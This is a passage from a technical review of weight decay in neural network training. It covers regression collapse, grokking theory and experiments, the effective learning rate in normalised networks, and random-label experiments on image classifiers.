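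This is consistent with the theorem about networks that end in linear layers. Fitting $K$ separate class labels with the squared loss requires an output of rank $K$, and a linear layer cannot increase the rank of its input, so the features before the linear layers need at least $K$ dimensions. Nonlinear layers can recover $K$ classes from fewer dimensions. The 2024 result also covers only global minima, so training could still end in collapse.

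### Collapse in regression

In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) define a version of neural collapse for networks that predict continuous targets, and measure it in every layer. In a collapsed layer, almost all the variation in the features lies in a subspace with as many dimensions as the target. The features are aligned with the targets and with the weights applied to them, and a linear map from the features predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does. They found several collapsed layers near the output in both fully connected and convolutional networks. This evidence describes networks at the end of training, and they leave the theory to future work.

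When a target has fewer dimensions than it appears to have, the features in the collapsed layers can have fewer too. In one data set, the target consists of four measurements of the running time of the same GPU program. These are so strongly correlated that the target is essentially one-dimensional, and the features in the collapsed layers also became one-dimensional. Rangamani and Unal suggest that such networks may have depths in the range where, in Jacot's theory, the penalty recovers the true rank.

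They then varied the weight decay while training a convolutional network to predict speed and steering angle from images in a driving simulator. Of the values 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005, only the largest produced collapse. With the smaller values, much of the variation in the features lay outside the target's subspace, and the weights were poorly aligned with the features. A fully connected network trained on synthetic data with a weight decay of 0.001 had collapsed layers, but its training and test losses were higher than with weaker decay.

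Rangamani and Unal conclude that weight decay is necessary for collapse and that collapsed solutions generalise. The driving experiment supports the first conclusion better than it supports a link between collapse and generalisation, because the networks that did not collapse also reached a low test loss.

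## Delayed generalisation on small tasks

In most training runs, a network fits its data and starts to generalise at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell what the L2 penalty contributes. But on some small tasks, the network fits its training set early, does no better than chance on new examples for a long time, and then improves, often abruptly. Researchers call this pattern grokking.

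### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about the order of the numbers or the rules of arithmetic. It trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

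Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become close to perfect. The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. When Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the table for another task, composing permutations of five objects, each 1% reduction in training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

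On the permutation task, weight decay helped more than any other change tested. Within a budget of 100,000 steps, it more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise, compared with most other changes, such as added noise. Decay towards the initial weights also helped, but less than decay towards zero. These runs used AdamW, so their weight decay was not exactly an L2 penalty. The million-step run on division used no weight decay.

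Lyu, Jin and colleagues reproduced the effect with plain gradient descent and an L2 penalty in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with step size $\eta=0.002$ and $\lambda=0.0001$. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, when test accuracy was still near chance, and test accuracy then jumped to 100% by about ten million steps. For comparison, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is five million steps. A weaker penalty or larger initial weights delayed the jump, and too strong a penalty made training accuracy collapse.

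### Fitting first, shrinking later

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that the same delay can occur in ridge regression, for overparameterised linear models with large random initial weights. As in the two-weight ridge example, the part of the weight vector in the span of the training inputs converges quickly. Each step multiplies its error by at most $1-\eta(\gamma+\lambda)$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$. The perpendicular part shrinks more slowly, by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. Until it has decayed, it adds random errors to the predictions on new inputs.

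In the paper's standard simulation, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the formulas imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Halving $\lambda$ raises the 12,000 to 24,000 but doesn't change the training figure. Starting with all weights at zero avoids the delay. The proof that the model eventually generalises assumes that there are enough examples and that the targets are noiseless and can be represented by the model.

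In a network, the weights that interpolate the data usually form a curved set. The two-scalar model $f(x)=abx$, with one example $x=1$, $y=1$, shows how the penalty acts on such a set. If training starts at $a=4$, $b=0.25$, the product $ab$ is already 1 and the gradient of the training loss is zero. The penalty pulls both weights towards zero, which lowers the product, and the training loss pushes the product back up. As a result, the weights move slowly along the curve $ab=1$.

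Under gradient flow, the difference $a^2-b^2$ decays exactly as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, as does the imbalance between linear layers in the proof of neural collapse. With $\lambda=0.001$, the difference falls from 15.9 to 0.1 by about $t=2{,}500$. At that point the weights are nearly equal, and the sum of their squares has fallen from 16.1 to 2.0.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training has two such phases for a general class of losses as $\lambda\to0$. Over any fixed length of time, the penalised path converges to the path of unpenalised gradient flow, which ends at a point on a set $\mathcal M$ of stationary points. Over times of order $1/\lambda$, the path moves along $\mathcal M$. In terms of the rescaled time $s=\lambda t$, it converges to the solution of

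$$\frac{dw}{ds}=-P_w\,w,$$

starting from the point where the first phase ended. Here $P_w$ projects onto the directions tangent to $\mathcal M$, along which the training loss is flat. The equation describes gradient flow on $\frac12\|w\|^2$, restricted to $\mathcal M$. On the curve $ab=1$ the tangent direction is $(a,-b)$, and the equation again gives the decay rate $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

For any fixed training time, a penalty can therefore be too weak to have a visible effect and still determine where training eventually ends. The delay is of order $1/\lambda$, as is the time that Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found wide networks take to reach their best accuracy.

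The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks. It also assumes that the unpenalised path stays bounded, which excludes classification problems in which the network can separate the classes, because the weights then grow without bound. Finally, $\mathcal M$ must be a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction that leaves it. This gives a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which keeps the path close to $\mathcal M$.

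Even under these assumptions, the slow phase need not reach the smallest norm on $\mathcal M$. For small $\lambda$, Boursier and colleagues prove only that training ends near points where no movement along $\mathcal M$ reduces the norm to first order. They found that training can end at interpolating weights that do not have the smallest norm in the two-layer ReLU networks of the 2026 landscape paper.

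### Why the change can be sudden

Slow shrinkage alone does not explain an abrupt jump in accuracy, but Lyu and colleagues prove that such a jump can occur in smooth homogeneous networks with large initial weights. They multiply a fixed vector of starting weights, at which the network outputs zero, by a large number $\alpha$, and let $\lambda$ shrink like a power of $1/\alpha$.

While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data. The network therefore behaves like a kernel predictor with the features it had at the start, even though the penalty is shrinking its weights roughly as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$. This ends when the weights reach ordinary size, at about

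$$t=\frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

For any small $c>0$, the network is still a kernel predictor at $(1-c)$ times this value. By $(1+c)$ times this value, its weights are close to ones that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimum-norm interpolation (or, in classification, for maximum margin). As $\alpha$ grows, the change takes up a vanishing fraction of the total training time. Unlike at infinite width, the outputs do not decay to zero, because a finite network can keep fitting the data by changing its features.

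Lyu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a network trained on 5% of the entries of a 97-by-97 multiplication table, which is a rank-one matrix. The kernel predictor predicts zero for every missing entry, whereas the least-norm solution has low rank and can recover the table. With $\alpha=10$, $\lambda=0.0001$ and $\eta=0.1$, the formula gives about 230,000 steps. In the experiment, the training loss fell within about ten steps, and the test loss dropped sharply after about a million. This discrepancy is not surprising, because the formula is a limit for large $\alpha$.

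For low-rank matrix completion with enough known entries, they also prove that gradient flow from a slightly randomised start converges to a global minimiser close to the true matrix. This is stronger than the first-order conditions in the general theorem.

### A smaller norm can help, hurt or do nothing

In the two-scalar example, the sum of squared weights falls by a factor of eight, but the product $ab$ never drops below 0.999. The function barely changes, so its test error barely changes. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir likewise say that their theorem does not by itself imply any improvement on test data.

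Where the function does change, its predictions can get better or worse. In the two-weight ridge example, a weak penalty slowly moves the weights from $(3,-1)$ to about $(1,1)$. If the true function is addition, the prediction for the input $(2,1)$ improves from 5 to about 3. If the true function is $3x_1-x_2$, the original prediction of 5 was correct, and the same movement makes it wrong.

Boursier and colleagues ran experiments in which favouring low-norm solutions helps recover the target. They used matrix factorisation to recover a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, with $\lambda=0.001$. The training loss was near zero by about $t=1$, but the learned matrix had too many large singular values. From about $t=100$ all but three singular values began to shrink, and by $t=10{,}000$ the network had recovered the true matrix. This is consistent with the nuclear norm penalty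 that L2 regularisation imposes on a product of two factors. A ReLU network with 100 neurons, trained on ten points from a function made of three ReLUs, also generalised late, although the theorem does not cover this case.

Lyu and colleagues construct examples of both improvement and harm with a "diagonal" linear network,

$$f(x)=\sum_k(u_k^2-v_k^2)\,x_k .$$

For a coefficient $c_k=u_k^2-v_k^2$, the smallest possible value of $u_k^2+v_k^2$ is $|c_k|$, so the L2 penalty on the weights is an L1 penalty on the coefficients. From large, equal initial weights, training first reaches the linear classifier with the largest margin relative to the L2 norm of its coefficients. Later it moves towards the largest margin relative to the L1 norm, which favours classifiers that use few coordinates.

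In one experiment, the correct label depended on three of the input's 100,000 coordinates, and the network had 256 training examples. Up to constants, standard bounds require about 300,000 examples for the classifier learned early in training and about 100 for the one learned late. As expected, the network first failed on test data and then reached 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the classes were far apart along a direction that involved many coordinates. With 32 examples, the network first reached 100% test accuracy and then fell to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call "misgrokking".

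Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study linear regression with Gaussian inputs and measure how the choice of norm affects the fall in test error as an already small training error approaches zero. The test error falls further with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty, and further when the true coefficients are sparser. They also construct a family of norms for which a small change in one parameter moves the solution from exact recovery to an error as large as that of always predicting zero. The training error is essentially zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

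### A theory for deeper networks

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study a broad class of deep residual networks, trained with the squared loss by gradient descent with weight decay. The layers must be analytic functions, which excludes the ReLU, and one layer must have more weights than there are target values. They also assume that setting all the weights to zero gives a stationary point of the training loss $\ell$, and that the loss is dissipative. This means that, wherever the gradient is longer than some threshold $\epsilon$,

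$$\nabla\ell(w)\cdot w\ \ge\ -\rho\,\|\nabla\ell(w)\|^2$$

for a constant $\rho>0$. The condition limits how strongly the data can push the weights outwards. The penalty must satisfy $\lambda<1/(2\rho)$.

For a small enough step size, they prove that step $s$ multiplies the penalised loss by at most

$$1-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta L}{2}\Big)\frac{2\mu_s}{n},$$

where $L$ bounds the curvature and $n$ is the number of examples. The number $\mu_s$ is positive, but it depends on the data and on the weights at that step, and the theorem gives no positive lower limit for the whole path. In ridge regression one knows before training that the gap to the minimum will shrink by at least a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. Here the guaranteed speed can vary along the path and become very slow.

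The bound also stops applying when $\|w\|$ falls below $2\epsilon/\lambda$, and any stationary point of the penalised loss that the path could reach lies inside that region. At such a point $\nabla\ell=-\lambda w$, and substituting this into the dissipativity condition would require $\rho\ge1/\lambda$ unless $w=0$ or the gradient is below the threshold. The theorem therefore does not cover the final convergence to a penalised minimum.

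Another theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches a neighbourhood of the interpolating weights, where the training loss is of order $\eta^2$. The theorem gives a fixed rate until the weights leave this neighbourhood. For small $\lambda$, that rate is of order $\lambda^2$ if the other constants stay the same, so halving $\lambda$ quadruples the guaranteed time, whereas in ridge regression it only doubles the time. The theorem does not guarantee convergence to a single point or to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood.

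This result assumes that the interpolating set separates the initial weights from a region around zero, so that shrinking weights must cross it. The curve $ab=1$ separates $(4,1)$ from the origin, but each additional target value typically removes a dimension from the interpolating set. A set with at least two dimensions fewer than the surrounding space cannot divide that space, just as a thread cannot divide a room. The assumption therefore fails for almost all targets when there is more than one target value.

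To study test error, Wang and colleagues divide the input space into cells, one around each training input. The test error is at most three times the sum of three parts:

- The data error is the squared difference between the true function and the training label of the cell, including noise in the label.
- The optimisation error is the squared training error, weighted by the probability of each cell.
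- The prediction variation is the squared change in the network's output between the training input and other points in its cell.

If the layers are approximately homogeneous, weight decay shrinks the bound on the prediction variation by a factor of $1-2\eta\lambda$ per step, down to a floor. The floor depends on how far the layers are from being homogeneous, on the gradient of the training loss and on the penalised loss. Generalisation is delayed when the optimisation error is already small but the prediction variation still takes on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to shrink. For the delayed generalisation to occur, the floor must be low enough and the weights must stay near the interpolating set for long enough. Wang and colleagues assume that the weights stay there but do not prove it.

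The theory also requires inputs from a continuous distribution, so it does not directly cover arithmetic tables. Wang and colleagues describe its connection to grokking as a qualitative mechanism, without precise predictions for particular tasks.

### Grokking without weight decay

The million-step run by Power and colleagues shows that grokking does not require weight decay, and later experiments show that it can occur without a fall in the weight norm. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports a two-layer network that grokked on modular arithmetic without weight decay while its weight norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same result for modular addition and subtraction with Adam. Norm reduction may cause grokking in other cases, but it cannot explain these.

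Whether grokking requires regularisation depends on the setting. Regularisation was necessary in the one-layer transformers of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes grokking to weight decay, which gradually favours a general solution over memorisation because the general solution needs a smaller weight norm. The paper describes grokking without weight decay as the biggest limitation of this account, and suggests that gradient descent has a similar but weaker bias. That would explain why grokking slows down as the penalty weakens but does not always disappear.

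In classification, training can favour low-norm solutions even while the norm of the weights rises. Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network keeps lowering the usual loss without changing the accuracy, while the direction of the weights can move towards a larger normalised margin. Lyu and colleagues found that their network eventually generalised perfectly without weight decay, although the transition was no longer sharp.

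This argument does not apply to regression, where rescaling the weights changes the predictions. Yet *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* also describes a polynomial regression task in which the norm rises as the network groks. The paper attributes grokking to a late change from the kernel regime to feature learning. In the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, weight decay causes that change by shrinking the weights, but it can evidently happen in other ways. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also found grokking with L1 and nuclear norm penalties in place of L2, even without large initial weights.

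*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of width 512 had similar norms when they grokked, with a mean root-mean-square weight of 0.0219 and a standard deviation of 0.0032. This is weak evidence that a network must reach a particular norm before it generalises, because weight decay was reducing all the norms at the time.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested how the weight norm affects grokking by rescaling the weights after every step to hold their norm fixed. They first measured the norm at which a two-layer network usually grokked on modular addition. The network still grokked when they held the norm above or below that value, but it took longer at larger norms. By their fitted formula, a 10% increase in the norm roughly doubles the time when the norm is within 15% of its usual value. Rescaling the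 weights only once had little effect, because training soon restored the norm. The delay at larger norms did not fully reappear on sparse parity, a task where the label depends on whether an even or odd number of a few relevant bits are on.

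## Networks with normalisation layers

Most modern deep networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers that pass through them. A neuron computes $w\cdot x$ before applying its activation function. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of this value over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. The network then multiplies the result by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Layer normalisation does the same, but computes the mean and standard deviation over all the neurons in a layer, separately for each example.

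Suppose a neuron computes 1 and 3 on a batch of two examples. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. Doubling $w$ changes the raw values to 2 and 6, the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to 2, and the normalised values are still −1 and 1. The training loss therefore satisfies

$$\ell(cw)=\ell(w)\quad\text{for every } c>0,$$

a property called scale invariance. With layer normalisation, as van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, notes, this holds only if all the weights in the layer scale together.

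### No minimiser and no stationary points

We first assume that scaling all the weights by the same positive factor does not change the loss. The L2 penalty then rules out a minimiser, whereas in ridge regression it guarantees a unique one. Halving any nonzero $w$ leaves the loss unchanged and divides the penalty by four, so it always lowers the penalised objective. The objective can come arbitrarily close to the lowest training loss but never reach it, because at $w=0$ normalisation would divide zero by zero. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the variance, and a minimiser then exists only because of that constant.

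The regularised loss has no stationary points either. Differentiating $\ell(cw)=\ell(w)$ with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $\nabla\ell(w)\cdot w=0$, so the gradient of the training loss is perpendicular to the weights. The gradient of the penalty, $\lambda w$, is parallel to them, so the two gradients cannot cancel.

Both results hold if at least one layer is normalised, because that layer's weights can shrink while the rest of the network stays the same. The results therefore apply to ordinary networks in which only some layers are scale-invariant.

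### The norm settles while the direction keeps turning

Only the direction of $w$ affects the function, but its length affects training. Differentiating the same identity with respect to $w$ gives $\nabla\ell(cw)=\nabla\ell(w)/c$, so halving the weights doubles the gradient. If $G$ is the length of the gradient at unit norm, its length at $w$ is $G/\|w\|$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then turns the weights by an angle of about

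$$\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\,G.$$

The factor $\eta/\|w\|^2$ is the effective learning rate ("learning rate" means step size). Weight decay keeps $\|w\|$ small and so raises the effective learning rate. Without decay, every step is perpendicular to the weights and so increases $\|w\|$, which lowers the effective learning rate.

With decay, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared norm after one step as

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w\|^2+\frac{\eta^2G^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

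The first term shrinks as a result of decay, and the second comes from the gradient, including the noise from sampling a few examples at a time. For small $\eta\lambda$, the two effects balance when

$$\|w\|^4=\frac{\eta G^2}{2\lambda},$$

and substituting this norm into the formula for the angle gives $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians per step. $G$ has dropped out. Layers with large gradients settle at larger norms, and all of them turn at the same rate.

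With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the weights turn by 0.01 radians per step, or about 0.6 degrees. The norm settles at 3.16 if $G=1$ and at 6.32 if $G=4$. Quadrupling $\lambda$ doubles the angle per step. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the cosine of the angle between the weights and their earlier direction is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ per step on average, so it drops to 0.37 after about 20,000 steps.

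Van Laarhoven derived the dependence of the norm on $\eta/\lambda$ by assuming that training had converged. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, point out that this assumption is contradictory, since weights that turn by a constant angle at every step have not converged. They prove that the norm still settles at a geometric rate if the average of $G^2$ stays constant and individual values are never too far below it. The expected squared error in $\|w\|^2$ is multiplied by about $1-4\eta\lambda$ at each step, down to a small floor caused by variation in $G^2$. For constant $G$, the angle per step also converges to $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$.

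With momentum $\alpha$, the angle becomes $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda/(1+\alpha)}$, or 0.0073 for the example when $\alpha=0.9$. Wan and colleagues measured angles close to the predicted values in a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) trained on ImageNet at a fixed step size.

### Evidence that the effective learning rate is what matters

If decay acts only through the effective learning rate, any other way of setting that rate should work equally well. Van Laarhoven tested this on a batch-normalised network with four convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Under stochastic gradient descent, the best step size was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, as expected if their product is what matters. When he rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every step, $\lambda$ made almost no difference unless it was large.

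Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 without decay, but after each epoch they rescaled each layer to the norm it had at that epoch in a network trained with decay. Each rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged when it was applied, yet the procedure removed almost the entire gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay. Without decay or rescaling, the effective learning rate fell about tenfold in the first 50 epochs.

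Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to gradient noise, which a higher effective learning rate amplifies. Earlier work had found that this noise acts as a regulariser. The rescaling experiment supports the claim that weight decay works through the learning rate more strongly than the claim that gradient noise causes the gain.

Their other two mechanisms concern K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales gradients using an approximation to the curvature. In a linear network, weight decay under one version of K-FAC is equivalent to penalising the squared size of the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Weight decay also keeps the weights from growing so large that a stabilising term in K-FAC outweighs the curvature information.

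### Decay as a growing step size

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, prove that one can replace decay exactly. Shrinking the weights by a factor $\rho$ has the same effect on later training as leaving them alone and multiplying the step size by $\rho^{-2}$. Stochastic gradient descent with decay therefore produces the same sequence of functions as training without decay in which the step size at step $t$ is

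$$\eta\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{-2t-1}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the step size grows by 0.01% per step. With momentum of 0.9, it grows about ten times as fast, which is a factor of 1.48 per epoch for Li and Arora's residual network on CIFAR-10. Over 80 epochs, this compounds to a factor of about 44 trillion. The weights also grew enormously, but the network trained normally because of its normalisation layers.

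The infinite-width formula in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* gives a similar result. A scale-invariant network is homogeneous of degree $k=0$, so the factor $e^{-2(k-1)\lambda t}$ becomes $e^{2\lambda t}$. The penalty therefore makes the kernel grow, whereas it makes the kernel decay in an ordinary ReLU network with two or more layers.

Li and Arora note that when a fully scale-invariant network is trained with infinitely small steps, the weights follow the same path of directions with an L2 penalty as without one, only faster. The penalty therefore has no effect on where training ends up, and any lasting benefit of weight decay must come from the finite size of the steps.

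### The intrinsic learning rate

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call the product $\eta\lambda$ the intrinsic learning rate. They model stochastic gradient descent as a continuous random process and show that, if the noise is roughly constant in size, the effective learning rate settles within a time of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The initial weights and step size have only a temporary influence.

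They conjecture that the function settles equally fast, meaning that the probability of each possible prediction stops depending on how training began. Standard theory for such random processes only guarantees this after a time that grows exponentially in $1/\eta$. To test the conjecture, they trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits 500 times under each of three schedules. Once the schedules reached the same $\eta\lambda$, the average training and test errors coincided, and the distributions of predictions on individual test images were also close.

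The theory also explains why the test error first falls but then creeps back up when people divide the step size by ten partway through training, as they often do. In the example, the division reduces the angle per step from 0.01 to 0.001. The norm then shrinks, and the angle climbs back to 0.0032. This may happen slowly, because the weights cannot shrink faster than decay allows. By the formula of Wan and colleagues, it takes at least 115,000 steps without momentum and about 11,500 with momentum of 0.9. They found that dividing the weights by $10^{1/4}$ when the step size changes brings the network to its new equilibrium immediately.

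A timescale of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ alone is not evidence of these dynamics. In *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, the time to best test accuracy scaled this way in convolutional networks both with and without batch normalisation, with similar constants.

### Why training does not converge

Sampling noise keeps the gradient from vanishing near a minimum, but training fails to converge even without it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

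$$\ell(x,y)=\frac{x^2}{x^2+y^2},$$

which is zero whenever $x=0$ and $y\neq0$. Near such a point the curvature in the $x$ direction is $2/y^2$. Gradient descent is stable there only while the step size times the curvature is below 2, or roughly while $y^2>\eta$. At $x\approx0$ there is almost no gradient to lengthen the weights, so decay shrinks $y$ until the condition fails. With $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.0005$ and $y=1$ at the start, this happens after about 23,000 steps. Then $x$ starts to jump from side to side with growing amplitude, and the loss rises. The larger gradients lengthen the weights again, which restores stability for a while.

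Li and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a residual network they trained on 1,000 images with full-batch gradient descent. The network repeatedly reached 100% training accuracy and then lost it.

Li and Arora prove a version of this for logistic regression on Gaussian inputs with large batches. With an L2 penalty alone, the objective is strongly convex and gradient descent gets close to the minimum. With batch normalisation alone, the weight norm grows, the effective learning rate falls, and training also converges. With both, training does not converge, and the classifier keeps returning to an error of order $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, however large the batches. At the values used above, the theorem implies that the error rate cannot stay below about 0.16% indefinitely. At that rate, the weights are 0.005 radians from the correct direction, which is half the angle they turn in one step at equilibrium.

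### Instability favours flat minima

Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) show in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* that this instability can be useful. They define spherical sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss after rescaling the weights to norm 1, which removes the arbitrary effect of the weights' length.

Once the network has reached a surface of minimisers, weight decay raises the effective learning rate to about 2 divided by the spherical sharpness, the limit of stability. Lyu and colleagues prove that the weights then oscillate across the surface, and that these oscillations push them along it towards lower sharpness. Each step corresponds to time $\eta\lambda$ in a gradient flow that reduces the logarithm of the sharpness.

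The proof assumes a smooth, fully scale-invariant loss, a small $\eta\lambda$, full-batch gradient descent and a starting point close to the surface. The largest curvature must also be unique at each point of the surface. The proof does not show that training reaches a global minimum.

For overparameterised linear regression with batch normalisation on the output, Lyu and colleagues prove that the flow converges to the minimum-norm solution from any starting point. A normalised model that fits the data exactly is equivalent to an ordinary linear model with some weight vector $\tilde w$, and its spherical sharpness is proportional to $\|\tilde w\|^2$, so the minimum-norm solution is also the flattest. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as $\lambda\to0$. With batch normalisation, however, the L2 penalty leads to it only with finite step sizes, since gradient flow can end at any interpolating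 solution.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a smooth, scale-invariant version of VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It fitted the training set after about 680 steps, with a test accuracy of 69.1%. Over the next 47,000 steps, sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. After a period of instability, accuracy reached 84.3%. Removing either weight decay or normalisation eliminated the effect. They give a bound on test error that includes the spherical sharpness, but it does not prove that flatter solutions predict better.

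### Parts that still depend on scale

Li and colleagues froze the final layer, the gains and the shifts in these experiments to make the networks fully scale-invariant. In ordinary training, the final layer usually has no normalisation after it, so the L2 penalty on its weights still limits the size of the outputs. If the features are fixed and the loss is convex, the guarantees of a linear model still hold for the final layer's weights.

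Weight decay on the final layer seems to matter little for test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues applied decay to the final layer only, to the other layers only, and to both. Almost all of the benefit came from the other layers, where a penalty on the norm is supposedly meaningless. In the rescaling experiment, however, decay on the final layer closed the small gap that remained.

The gains and shifts can also be partly redundant. In a network without skip connections, if a layer is followed by a ReLU and the next layer is normalised, multiplying all of the layer's gains and shifts by the same positive factor has no effect on the output. Van Laarhoven found in preliminary experiments that penalising them made no difference, and people often leave them out of the penalty.

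*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) shows that the gains and shifts make $\eta$ and $\lambda$ less interchangeable. The angle the weights turn at each step depends on $\eta\lambda$, while the speed at which the gains and shifts move depends on $\eta$ alone. When Kosson et al. held $\eta\lambda$ fixed in a small residual network, accuracy varied considerably with $\eta$. The gains and shifts hardly moved when $\eta$ was too small and changed too fast when it was too large. Weight decay therefore also sets how fast the weights turn relative to the other parameters.

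If weights are not scale-invariant, the gradient can have a component along them. Kosson and colleagues calculate that this component acts like additional decay, positive or negative. In the final layer of a ResNet-50, it partly cancelled the real decay and slightly slowed the weights' rotation.

Decay also affects sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss, in networks without scale invariance. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected ReLU network by full-batch gradient descent with $\eta=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.02$. The usual stability argument predicts that sharpness will settle near $2/\eta-\lambda=99.98$, but it settled near 80. Their explanation is that shrinking the weights directly reduces sharpness, and with enough decay this outweighs training's tendency to increase it. In convolutional networks, sharpness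 stayed near the usual limit, and decay mainly damped its oscillations.

### Setting the angle directly

Kosson and colleagues also tested whether one can dispense with decay and control the angle itself. They extended the calculation of the equilibrium to other optimisers by treating training as a random walk, which is an approximation and not a theorem. For AdamW, the angle is

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

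where $\beta_1$ controls the averaging of gradients. They then built optimisers that hold each neuron's norm constant and turn its weights by the predicted angle on average.

A small image transformer trained on ImageNet with AdamW reached 72.1% accuracy with decay and 69.3% without. The fixed-angle version reached 71.3% with the same settings and 72.5% after light tuning. On a translation task, the fixed-angle version did much worse than AdamW with the same settings, because AdamW's decay had been too weak to bring the weights to equilibrium during training. Light tuning restored the performance. A fixed angle therefore reproduces the benefit of decay in these cases, but the formula gives the right angle only if ordinary training would have spent most of its time at equilibrium.

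The fixed-angle optimisers also needed less warmup, which means starting with a small step size and raising it gradually. In ordinary training, weight vectors that start below their equilibrium norm turn too fast at first, and Kosson and colleagues suggest that warmup helps partly by limiting this.

Networks also seem to perform better when all their neurons turn at similar speeds. When Kosson and colleagues made some neurons turn faster or slower than others, performance fell, and retuning did not restore it. Adam with an L2 penalty produces such an imbalance because its equilibrium angle depends on the size of the gradient. In one residual network, the angles differed about thirtyfold between layers under Adam with L2 but were similar under AdamW. Forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds roughly closed the accuracy gap between the two optimisers.

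## Image classifiers

Image classifiers provided the first strong evidence against the classical explanation of why large networks generalise. According to that explanation, regularisation keeps a network from fitting noise, so a network that fits its training data well has found a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by training standard networks on images with random labels.

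### Fitting random labels

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" reports an experiment in which each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 received one of the ten labels at random, so nothing the networks learned could help on test images. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with batch normalisation, reached 100% training accuracy with the same settings as for the true labels, while its test accuracy was at chance level, 9.8%.

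Most of these runs used no regularisation. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, but AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed to converge. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, weight decay lowered a larger Inception's training accuracy on random labels from 95.2% to 87.8%. The penalty therefore makes memorisation harder, but most of these networks still memorised most or all of the random labels.

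Removing weight decay lowered test accuracy only slightly when the networks were trained on the true labels. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random crops and similar changes to the training images).

| Network | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | 77.4% | 76.1% |
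| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.4% | 50.5% |

The effect was larger on ImageNet. Test accuracy was 59.8% without regularisation and 67.2% with weight decay alone. Data augmentation alone gave 73.0%, and adding decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) raised this to 77.8%. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had reported that tuned weight decay improved generalisation only slightly, and that test error kept falling as networks grew, with or without decay.

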